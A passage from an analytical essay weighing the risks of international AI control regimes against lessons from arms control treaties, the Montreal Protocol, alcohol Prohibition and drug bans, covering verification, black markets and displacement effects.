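Estimates of the original risk fall on both sides of these thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents put it lower. Yoshua Bengio has said 20 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, a broader category than extinction, at 10 to 25 percent. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that the true figure may be zero.

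More evidence may not settle the matter. Bostrom notes that one scholar put the chance of the United States and the Soviet Union avoiding nuclear war at below 50 percent, while others think the danger was always very low. They disagree even though historians have had decades to study the Cold War.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason for caution, since nobody would run a power station with a 10 percent chance of disaster. But nobody would accept a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny either. The risk that a control regime adds is just as hard to estimate, so appealing to caution doesn't settle which risk to take.

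The 10 percent figure also weakens the argument that governments would comply willingly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect compliance because they think superintelligence means certain death, and they admit that a government might gamble at 5 percent. Some might still gamble at 10 percent, and the regime would then need more threats and force, which would raise the risk of war.

### Harms that could be permanent

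Societies could recover from past control regimes partly because those regimes had limits. American voters could elect a Congress that wanted to end Prohibition, and they could see that other countries managed without it. A worldwide regime with strong surveillance could weaken elections and leave no other country to compare with, and might therefore last much longer. No such regime has ever existed, so past recoveries give only limited reassurance about one.

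Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that states already ban many things, including chemical weapons, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. This is a good reply to the idea that any global ban leads to tyranny. It is less convincing about the monitoring of researchers' jobs and whereabouts, which their model treaty allows. Nuclear inspectors mostly track uranium and plutonium, but a ban on AI research has to track people and ideas. The amount of surveillance required depends on how many people can do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate thousands or tens of thousands, which would require far less surveillance than Bostrom's scenario of a camera around every neck. If anyone with a home computer could do AI research, the surveillance required would be much closer to that scenario.

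Their second answer is that the present course is more likely to produce a tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would prevent that as well as reduce the risk of extinction. But this danger arises only if somebody can control superintelligence. People who are unsure about that can count both dangers, while those who are certain that nobody can control it, like Yudkowsky and Soares, can argue for a halt only from the risk of extinction.

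### Leaders who overstate threats

Political leaders have often exaggerated dangers to win support. During the 1960 campaign, Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. After he took office, it became clear that the United States was well ahead. In August 1964, President Lyndon Johnson told Americans that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but Congress gave him authority that he used to escalate the Vietnam War. Claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 are a later example.

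Exaggerating the risk can make a harmful regime look beneficial. If the true risk is 3 percent and a government says it is 10, the public will expect the illustrative regime to cut the risk from 10 percent to 7, when it would actually raise it from 3 percent to 4.2. The temptation to exaggerate grows with the stakes, because even a small probability of extinction seems to justify almost anything.

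The warnings about AI do not fit this pattern neatly. Many come from scientists, who would gain no police powers or armies from a treaty, and President Trump opposes global regulation. Heads of AI companies, who have also given warnings, might profit from rules that kept out smaller rivals, but a halt would stop their own training runs. The incentive to exaggerate would be stronger once a treaty existed, because a government could then use a claimed violation to justify attacking a rival. To prevent this, the model treaty requires its agency to give every member enough information to judge for itself whether a violation has occurred. But this rule covers training runs that states declare. For secret sites, the agency would depend heavily on what national intelligence services and whistleblowers chose to tell it.

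## The view that design decides, and doubts about historical comparison

The model treaty's limits on inspections, emergency powers and force make sense only if past regimes did damage because of particular features that the drafters of a new regime can change. Many arms control scholars think this is the case, so they study where earlier agreements broke down and propose rules to prevent a repeat. Other scholars doubt that the history of missiles and chemicals applies much to software. Their doubts matter to treaty designers because lessons from past regimes are useful only if AI controls could fail in the same way.

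### Lessons from five security agreements

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses, describes a case of cheating or obstruction in each, and concludes that verification is essential. Its main evidence is the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which has no inspectors. The secret Soviet programme that Thierer cites employed more than 50,000 people and lasted until 1991. Other governments learned how large it was only when two insiders defected, in 1989 and 1992. But more careful drafting would not have filled the gap in the convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a system of checks that experts had proposed, partly to protect companies' secrets and partly because its ambassador thought cheats could still hide work at undeclared sites.

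The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, which may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of a 41-member council can stop the inspection. No member has ever made such a demand. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The convention's governing body suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but harsher penalties needed approval from the UN Security Council, where Russia used its veto.

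Wasil and colleagues therefore want the designers of an AI agreement to decide what its agency may do without the Security Council. More independence has a drawback, as the model treaty shows. The treaty's own council reviews an attack only afterwards, which avoids the veto but makes it easier to attack because of a mistake.

Voting rules also matter. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive goods, decides everything by consensus and has no way to expel a member. After Russia invaded Ukraine, it used its seat to block updates to the control lists, and other members had to coordinate outside the arrangement. A treaty between two states avoids that kind of deadlock but depends on their relations. In August 2022, Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.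 It suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose for the United States and China would also depend on relations between its members.

Agreements also attract members by sharing benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear plants, helps its members use nuclear energy. Sharing benefits makes a regime less unequal, but it can also spread the dangerous technology. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) examines Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Vermeer judges that it probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also produced much of today's system for preventing that spread. An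 AI agreement could let members use a model without giving them its parameters. That would be safer, but members would depend on whoever held the parameters.

Most of these lessons concern states that break the rules rather than the damage a regime does when it works. Better verification can prevent a wrongful accusation, and shared benefits reduce inequality, but none of the five cases offers a remedy for the ratchet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to prevent the ratchet from the start. They want any new AI policy to target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, to cost little if the danger never appears, and to avoid creating an apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. The last criterion is hard to apply because governments seldom expect to misuse an agency when they set it up.

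### What verification costs

Verification can itself do harm. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts from the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt, and how much spying by the other side's inspectors, a government was willing to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year banned tests everywhere except underground, where checking would have been most intrusive.

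Daley concludes that governments should choose a deal modest enough to verify, and should agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it starts. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries could keep training, with less reason to fear a surprise from the other.

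Even this modest bargain has a problem, which Daley takes from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Access that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike in a war. AI makes the problem worse, because better software for analysing the records would help inspectors catch cheats but also infer more secrets. If the two sides hide more to protect themselves, doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can cite it to demand still more access. Daley also limits his proposal to a world in which neither country expects a small lead to become permanent, because the leading country would otherwise have no reason to warn its rival.

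The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly are more hopeful about the incentives. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), they argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain how companies develop and release such systems in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Their design lesson is to regulate a process that leaves a record, and they base it on the two countries' strategic position. The choice of auditor would matter a great deal, because a report from an auditor hired by the company, as under the White House accord, would do little to reassure Beijing.

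In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn designers against merging two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks activity inside a state to detect in time whether anyone is diverting civilian material to weapons. Arms control treaties let states check each other, sometimes with inspectors on site and sometimes only from a distance. An AI regime might need both, but a method that shows what one data centre is doing would not show whether China as a whole is keeping to a limit.

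Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical. American planners never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and Panda and McKeon want AI negotiators to resist designing everything around the worst case. They also advise preparing the technical work before a political opening appears. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured the force of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. In 1990 both governments ratified a limit on underground tests that they had signed in 1974.

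The American and Chinese governments are at an earlier stage. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that their new AI dialogue and incident channel have no verification or enforcement. It compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. Such measures carry little risk of a wrongful accusation, but they don't restrict what anyone builds.

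### The Montreal Protocol

The best evidence that design can prevent harm comes from environmental policy. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. They also destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production of CFCs, and they soon decided to end it. Rich countries had to stop by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. Since 1991, a fund paid for by rich countries has given poorer ones more than $4 billion to convert their factories. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

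World production of CFCs fell from more than a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the Montreal Protocol will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The model behind this estimate assumes that nobody would have controlled CFCs without the treaty, so it may overstate the effect. The benefit would still be very large if the true figure were half as high.

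The Montreal Protocol created a black market. After rich countries stopped producing CFCs, many of their cars and refrigerators still needed them, and factories in Russia, China and India were still making the chemicals. The United States also taxed new CFCs heavily, which made smuggling more profitable. Smugglers often labelled new gas as recycled, because trade in recycled CFCs was still legal. Estimates from the mid-1990s, which were very uncertain, put the illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year, or roughly 2 percent of peak production. Officials in Miami ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value.

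The later deadlines that made the treaty acceptable to poorer countries therefore also gave smugglers a source of supply. Governments responded in 1997 by agreeing to license imports and exports, donors paid Russia to close its factories, and the old equipment gradually wore out. Smuggling continued on a smaller scale, but it never threatened the treaty's main result or produced anything like the violence of the cocaine trade.

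A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that annual worldwide emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2019 other scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the rise. Most of the remaining emissions came from old foam and appliances.

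Scientists in several countries could sample the same air and check each other's results, which made a false accusation difficult and meant nobody had to trust an intelligence service to establish this breach. Even so, it took about six years to detect the rise and publish it.

The ban on CFCs worked in large part because producers could make other gases that cooled refrigerators and filled foam nearly as well. Switching therefore cost users little and gave chemical companies something new to sell. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. But some of the replacements are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

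A ban on the most capable AI models would have no such help. The ability that makes a model valuable to a chemist or programmer is largely what makes it dangerous, and nobody knows how to separate the two. Older models and specialised systems, which the proposed halts would allow, could replace the forbidden ones only for some uses. Cheating might also promise a greater reward, since a country that secretly trained a leading model might hope for a military advantage, whereas one that secretly made CFCs gained slightly cheaper insulation.

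AI also lacks an equivalent of the air samples. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's code and parameters give no comparable sign of how it will behave. Outsiders can detect the large amount of electricity a data centre uses, but this doesn't show whether its computers are running a banned model or serving customers with a permitted one.

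### Do historical comparisons mislead?

Nuclear weapons are the comparison that AI researchers use most and critics attack most. In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, researchers repeatedly stress that AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Many conclude that AI governance should not simply copy the IAEA.

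Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races. It also makes it possible to discuss drastic ideas, since governments once seriously considered giving up control of atomic energy. And it provides warnings. Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, notes that Soviet spies got through the wartime security around the American bomb project, and he argues that no AI company should count on secrecy to gain time for safety work. Boudreaux, whom she also reviews, finds that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for UN ownership of uranium mines, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

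A historical case can supply vocabulary or a bold idea without being evidence of anything, but a warning has to be evidence, and it needs a real similarity as much as a recommendation would. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if a proposed AI treaty would also fix one country's lead in place. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the plan closely, also acknowledge that one episode cannot show which of several possible causes was decisive. The other possible causes they list are growing Cold War hostility, worries about sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics.

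Vermeer tries to avoid relying on one analogy by comparing four technologies. He describes genetic engineering as it stood in the 1970s.

| Technology | Serious security or safety risk | Hard to enter the field | Physical items to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

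His advice depends on which row AI comes to resemble. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and reliant on hardware that governments can track, something like the nuclear system might work. If its dangers are small, governments could leave most of the rules to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he recommends working with scientists on shared rules, as with genetic engineering, and warns against repeating American policy on encryption. In 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume gene-splicing experiments that researchers had voluntarily paused. That worked because the group was fairly small and agreed about the risks. A 2023 open letter calling for AI companies to pause lacked such agreement, and even many of its signatories ignored it.

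Vermeer treats these as alternative futures, but parts of AI already fit different rows, because training a leading model takes far more chips than running a published one. A government might therefore use the nuclear case as a guide to controls on training and the encryption case as a guide to controls on open-weight models, and expect different results from each.

The sharpest dispute about the nuclear analogy is over the line between peaceful and military uses. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, say that nuclear technology has "hard lines" and AI has none. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. An AI system that helps scientists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and no separate mode or component distinguishes the harmful use.

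In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disagrees about the history. Röhrlich says most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where the line lay. Governments settled these arguments through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the controls that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable.

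The technical facts support Röhrlich's view. The same centrifuges make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, and a plant that has enriched uranium to power-station level has done well over half the work of reaching bomb grade. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for civilian use, although Klyman and Piliero say this extraction has no peaceful purpose. So AI's lack of a natural line between peaceful and military uses does not by itself make an agreement impossible.

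But Klyman and Piliero are right that AI is harder to measure than enriched uranium, and this matters more for enforcement. Once governments agree on an enrichment limit, an inspector can test a sample against it, and the result is a good indication of how close a country is to a bomb. Inspectors might also measure the computation in a training run, but the total is a much weaker indication of what the model can do, because methods keep improving, and it reveals almost nothing about how people will use the model. Governments could set a limit for AI, but they would have to keep revising it.

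### A test for carrying lessons over

Both positions point to the cause of a past harm as the thing to examine. A resemblance between two technologies is weak evidence if the harm came from something they do not share. A large difference between them may not matter if the cause is present in both. Four questions help to find out:

1. What was the harm, how large was it, and how much of it would have happened without the regime?
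2. What caused it? The answer has to be specific enough to look for elsewhere. "The ban failed" is not a cause, but "people still needed a product that only foreign factories could legally make" is.
3. Did the harm shrink when the cause weakened, or fail to appear where the cause was missing?
4. Does a particular AI proposal contain the same cause, and could its designers remove it?

CFC smuggling, an illegal trade of perhaps 20,000 tonnes a year, arose because old equipment still needed the gas, factories in other countries could still make it, and the price difference was large. It shrank as factories closed and equipment wore out. American export controls on AI chips create a similar incentive to smuggle, since Chinese companies want chips that buyers in many other countries can legally obtain. But this incentive is less likely to fade with time, because each new generation of chips creates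 new demand. Under a worldwide halt to large training runs, no country would allow such runs, but people could still buy the chips for other purposes and secretly use them for training.

The secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected because nobody had the right to inspect laboratories, and because work on dangerous microbes can look like ordinary medical research. A treaty to halt AI development that monitored large data centres would remove much of this problem for training, but not for a ban on research into better algorithms, which can look like any other programming.

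The test also applies to successes. Scientists detected the hidden CFC-11 production because the gas spreads through air that anyone can sample, and AI training releases no comparable trace. An AI treaty should therefore not count on matching the Montreal Protocol's record of finding hidden violations, even if it copies the protocol's fund and staggered deadlines.

Answers to the second question will often be uncertain, especially where there is only one case, as with the Baruch Plan. The evidence is stronger when the same cause has produced the same harm under several different regimes. The test also cannot reveal harms that no earlier regime could have caused. Researchers in Hatz's review who favour controlling chips as governments control uranium admit that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. The historical record offers little guidance on that kind of danger.

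## Do bans create more dangerous markets? Alcohol and drugs

Alcohol and drug bans are easier to study than most control regimes because states, counties and countries imposed and lifted them at different times, which lets researchers compare places with and without a ban. Economists also have an account of how a ban can make a market more dangerous, and it is specific enough that researchers can look for the same process under other control regimes.

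### How a ban changes a market

A ban first raises prices. Sellers have to hide their goods, bribe officials, replace what the police seize and pay workers enough to risk prison, and they pass these costs on to customers. Some customers buy less or quit, as the ban's supporters want, but total spending does not necessarily fall. If the price rises fivefold and people buy half as much, they spend two and a half times as much as before, all of it with sellers willing to break the law.

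Sellers in a banned market also cannot use the courts. Legal businesses have frequent disputes, and Owens (2009), in *Are underground markets really more violent?*, counts 13.6 million civil cases in American state courts in 2006. A bootlegger whose supplier cheats him cannot sue, and he will not call the police if a rival steals his stock. That leaves force, and an illegal firm has less to lose by using it than a legal one because its workers are already breaking the law. Buyers lose protection too, since no inspector checks the product and a customer who falls ill has no company to sue.

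Bans also favour concentrated products, because the main cost of an illegal sale is avoiding detection and a small package is easier to hide. Suppose a smuggler spends $20 to move each litre of drink, whatever its strength. A litre of 5 percent beer contains 50 millilitres of alcohol, so smuggling adds 40 cents per millilitre of alcohol. A litre of 40 percent spirits contains 400 millilitres, so smuggling adds only 5 cents. If alcohol cost 5 cents a millilitre in both drinks before the ban, it now costs 45 cents in beer and 10 cents in spirits, and many beer drinkers will switch to spirits.

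American prices moved this way in the 1920s. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* reports that beer prices rose by more than 700 percent and spirits prices by 270 percent. The institute, a libertarian think tank that favours legalisation, also says that Americans drank more spirits than before the ban. That claim is less certain than the price figures, since nobody recorded sales during Prohibition.

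None of this proves that a ban increases violence overall. Owens uses a standard division of drug-related violence into three kinds: intoxicated people attack others, users rob to pay for the drug, and dealers fight over the trade. A ban that reduces use should reduce the first kind, may increase the second because prices are higher, and should increase the third. Livingston, in a draft of *Murder and the Black Market*, puts the two main effects in one equation:

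murders = size of the market × (chance that a buyer kills + chance that a seller kills)

A ban makes the market smaller and the sellers more violent. Economic theory cannot predict which effect is larger, so researchers have to measure both.

### How much less Americans drank

Prohibition banned the trade in alcohol but left drinking itself legal. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates how much people drank from death, mental hospital and police records that tend to rise and fall with drinking. It concludes that consumption fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level at the start of Prohibition, then rose to 60 or 70 percent of that level within several years as the illegal supply grew. Consumption was about the same just after repeal as just before it.

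*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) puts alcohol consumption per person in 1934 at 37 percent of its 1910 peak, and Americans did not pass that peak until the 1970s. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* treats this as a lasting success for public health. Some of the fall, however, came from the Great Depression. Cigarette smoking, which was legal throughout, also fell by about 15 percent per person between 1929 and 1933.

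Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking causes, by about 10 to 20 percent. Several scholars had credited the ban with cutting these deaths by half. Deaths averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people a year during Prohibition and 11.5 in the other years between 1900 and 1997, but the rate had started falling in 1908 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, a year before national Prohibition began. Dills and Miron based their estimate on comparisons of states over time, allowing for other influences.

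The earlier state bans had done very little. Thirty-two states passed them before 1920, but those states were mostly rural and many of the laws were weak. Alabama, for instance, let each citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) had reached an even more sceptical conclusion, that Prohibition had a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it.

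Prohibition probably reduced drinking, by a great deal at first and by much less later. It also changed where alcohol came from and where people drank it. Canadian customs recorded 665,000 gallons of whisky leaving for the United States in 1925 and 1.2 million in 1928, according to Owens's draft. Drinkers moved from saloons to private homes and illegal bars, where more women joined them.

### Poisoned alcohol and its death toll

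The biggest source of illegal liquor was industrial alcohol, which Prohibition exempted because factories needed it for paints and solvents. Since 1906 the government had exempted this alcohol from the tax on drinkable spirits if manufacturers made it undrinkable, usually by adding some wood alcohol, which can blind or kill. Bootleggers stole the alcohol and hired chemists to remove the additives. The Treasury responded by ordering stronger formulas. By mid-1927 these could contain up to 10 percent wood alcohol, which is very hard to remove.

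Buyers could not protect themselves. In 1923 the government's chief Prohibition chemist admitted that only a skilled chemist with a good laboratory could detect wood alcohol, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019). The Anti-Saloon League, which had led the campaign for Prohibition, lobbied to remove the word "poison" from the containers. Deborah Blum, a science journalist who wrote a history of poisoning in the period, told National Geographic (*Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway*) that officials did not mean to kill people but continued once they knew they were doing so.

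Writers often say the programme killed 10,000 people. The Saturday Evening Post traces the number to a book by Edward Behr and says no one seems to know how it was derived. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Government Purposely Poison 10,000 Americans During Prohibition?* (2017) traces it to a 2010 article by Blum, which gives no source.

A total of ten thousand deaths is possible, but nobody has shown how to arrive at it. The Post reports 400 deaths from adulterated alcohol in the year before the Treasury strengthened the formula and 700 in 1927. At 700 a year, the total from 1927 to 1933 would be 4,900. Jacks and colleagues cite an estimate from Blum of at least 1,600 a year, which would make about 11,000 over the same period. They also cite New York's chief medical examiner, who blamed poisoned liquor for 11,700 deaths in 1927 alone, almost 17 times the Post's figure for that year.

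Jacks and colleagues used a better method. Cities legalised alcohol at different times after 1933, so the researchers compared deaths from 1933 to 1936 in cities that had legalised it and cities that had not. Legalisation was associated with an 11.6 percent fall in deaths from accidents other than car crashes, or about 3,277 fewer deaths a year in American cities. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to fewer poisonings.

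This is the most careful estimate, but it measures more than the effect of the Treasury's poison. The category includes drownings and lightning strikes, and its poisonings include those from badly made moonshine. The result also just misses statistical significance when the comparison is limited to cities in the same state and year.

The ban caused most of these deaths, because people would have had clean alcohol if drinking had been legal. The decision to strengthen the poison, a brutal way of enforcing the ban, caused fewer, since bootleggers were already selling dangerous liquor. If the whole rise from 400 to 700 deaths a year came from the new formula, it killed about 300 people a year, or roughly 2,000 by the time of repeal. This estimate is crude because both death counts are uncertain.

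### Murder

The recorded national murder rate rose sharply during Prohibition and fell after repeal, but much of the rise comes from adding states to the count. Only ten states sent death records to the Census Bureau in 1900, and the rest joined over the next 33 years. States that joined just before Prohibition had especially high murder rates, so adding them raised the national average.

Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, the published version of the earlier draft, avoids this problem by following individual states as they adopted and dropped bans. On average, murder rates did not rise when alcohol became illegal, and population changes explain most of the trend. In LSE's *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014), Owens explains that the illegal trade did lead to extra killings, but a fall in drunken killings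 essentially offset them. Owens (2014), in *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence*, found signs of both effects in the victims' ages. Bans shifted murder towards people in their twenties, as modern drug markets do.

Livingston thinks states are a poor comparison because they chose whether to ban alcohol, possibly for reasons related to crime. Rural voters mostly forced bans on large cities, and only two of the 64 cities in the draft study ever voted for a local ban. Livingston used arrests for drunkenness to measure drinking and found more murders per arrest under a ban. A ban would lower a city's murder rate only if it cut those arrests by at least 33 percent, which some cities achieved. That threshold implies that an illegal market was about one and a half times as deadly as a legal market of the same size.

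The two economists therefore disagree less about the total than about what the 1920s show about illegal markets. In the published version of *Murder and the black market*, Livingston (2016) found that state bans reduced murder in cities as soon as enforcement began but had no measurable effect after three years. That pattern would make sense if drinking fell quickly and then recovered, as Miron and Zwiebel's figures suggest, while gangs became established. It is also compatible with Owens's finding of no average increase.

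Murder did rise in some places under alcohol controls. *Homicide in Chicago from 1890 to 1930* (Asbridge and Weerasinghe, 2009) found that murder rose by 21 percent during Prohibition while alcohol-related murders did not change, which makes it hard to blame either drunkenness or bootlegging directly. In South Carolina, a state monopoly on alcohol from 1893 encouraged a black market. *Blind Tigers and Red-Tape Cocktails* (Bodenhorn, 2016) found that murder rose by about 30 to 60 percent in the counties that enforced the controls more strictly. Jacks and colleagues found that the repeal of Prohibition had no clear effect on murder. The safest conclusion is that bans made the alcohol trade more violent but did not reliably raise the number of murders.

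### What the ban prevented

The strongest evidence in Prohibition's favour comes from infant deaths. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) compared counties that legalised alcohol after 1933 with counties that stayed dry. Infant deaths rose by 4.0 percent in counties that legalised it, and by 4.7 percent in neighbouring dry counties, whose residents could drive across the border. Together these increases amount to 26,960 additional infant deaths from 1934 to 1939, or about 4,493 a year. *Legalise it*, the team's VoxEU article, reports some evidence that heavy drinkers drank more during pregnancy, though other causes are possible. The same team's *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* found that people born in the 1930s in states that had legalised alcohol had death rates 3.3 percent higher between 1990 and 2004.

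Jacks and colleagues conclude that repeal probably harmed public health overall in the short run, since the extra infant deaths outnumber the 3,277 deaths that repeal prevented in cities each year. The difference is about 1,200 deaths a year, and I would not rely on it.

The comparison is uneven because one figure covers the whole country and the other only its cities. The infant estimate has also nearly doubled from 13,665 in the first version of the study. The alcohol evidence does not show that Prohibition killed more people than it saved, nor does it firmly show the opposite.

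### Drugs that move and drugs that change

The United Nations body that oversees the international bans on heroin, cocaine and other drugs has described their side effects. In 2008 Antonio Maria Costa, then head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, listed five unintended consequences of drug control in a paper called *Making Drug Control "Fit for Purpose"*:

- a huge criminal market
- a shift of money and attention from public health to policing
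- the movement of production from one country to another
- the movement of users from one drug to another
- the exclusion of drug users from ordinary society

Costa still defended the bans. His office estimated that the world produced about 41,600 tonnes of opium in 1906–07 and fewer than 9,000 in 2007, although the world's population had grown about fourfold. The bans don't explain all of that fall, since most of the early production was in China, where a revolutionary government later suppressed it by force.

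Two of the items on Costa's list are forms of displacement, and economists have measured both. In Mexico, enforcement moved the trade from place to place. President Felipe Calderón, of the conservative National Action Party (PAN), began a military campaign against traffickers in December 2006, and mayors from his party tended to cooperate with it. Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) compares towns where a PAN candidate for mayor narrowly won with towns where one narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close elections, so the two groups of towns should otherwise have been alike.

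In an earlier version of the study, the probability of a drug-related killing in a given month was 8.4 percentage points higher after a narrow PAN victory. Such killings happened in only about 6 percent of the months in the sample. Most of the victims were involved in the drug trade. Dell attributes the increase to rivals moving in to take territory after crackdowns weakened the gang that controlled it.

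Dell also modelled the cheapest road routes from drug-producing areas to the American border and predicted where traffickers would go when a PAN victory made a town more costly to cross. Police seized more drugs along the predicted detours, and the probability of a killing there rose by about 1.4 percentage points. Drugs were illegal in every town Dell studied, so the comparison measures the effect of stricter enforcement, not of the ban itself. Bodenhorn likewise found more murders in the stricter South Carolina counties.

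The movement of users from one drug to another can follow even a small change to a legal product. OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases its dose slowly. Users found that they could crush a pill and get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the manufacturer replaced it with a version that was hard to crush. Two teams of economists studied what happened next:

- Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Liccardo Pacula, in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), compared states by how many people had misused OxyContin before the change. Misuse fell most where it had been most common, and heroin deaths rose most in the same states. An earlier version attributed as much as 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new pill.
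- William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), looked for the month in which national trends changed. Opioid use stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began climbing in September. Deaths grew faster where heroin and painkillers had been easier to get. They estimated that a heroin death replaced each painkiller death that the change prevented.

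The studies reach the same main finding using different comparisons, which makes it fairly strong. Neither can show how many people avoided addiction because the new pill was harder to abuse, a benefit that would take years to appear. But Powell and Pacula reported in 2021 that the same states later had faster growth in deaths from illegal fentanyl, which is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin. Its strength also makes it easier to smuggle, since a package small enough to post can hold thousands of doses.

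### A shortage that saved lives

Supply controls do not always fail in this way. Around the start of 2001, heroin suddenly became scarce across Australia. Its price rose and its purity fell. Opioid overdose deaths among people aged 15 to 54 dropped from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001, and they stayed low for years. Some users switched to cocaine or methamphetamine, but deaths from those drugs did not rise nearly as much as opioid deaths fell.

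Researchers disagree about why the shortage happened. The police credited large seizures and the arrest of major importers. Others pointed to falling production in Burma, the main source, and to Asian trafficking groups moving into methamphetamine. Louisa Degenhardt, Peter Reuter and colleagues reviewed the explanations in 2005 and thought better-funded policing had probably contributed, because a few large syndicates imported most of the heroin. No other rich country had a comparable shortage at the time, which suggests that Asian production alone doesn't explain it, though Australia depended more on Burmese heroin than most.

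Australia's case differs from the OxyContin case in two ways. Only a few groups could supply the country in bulk, so losing some of them mattered. And the drugs Australian users turned to were less likely to kill them than heroin, while Americans who gave up OxyContin turned to something more lethal.

### Oregon changes its mind

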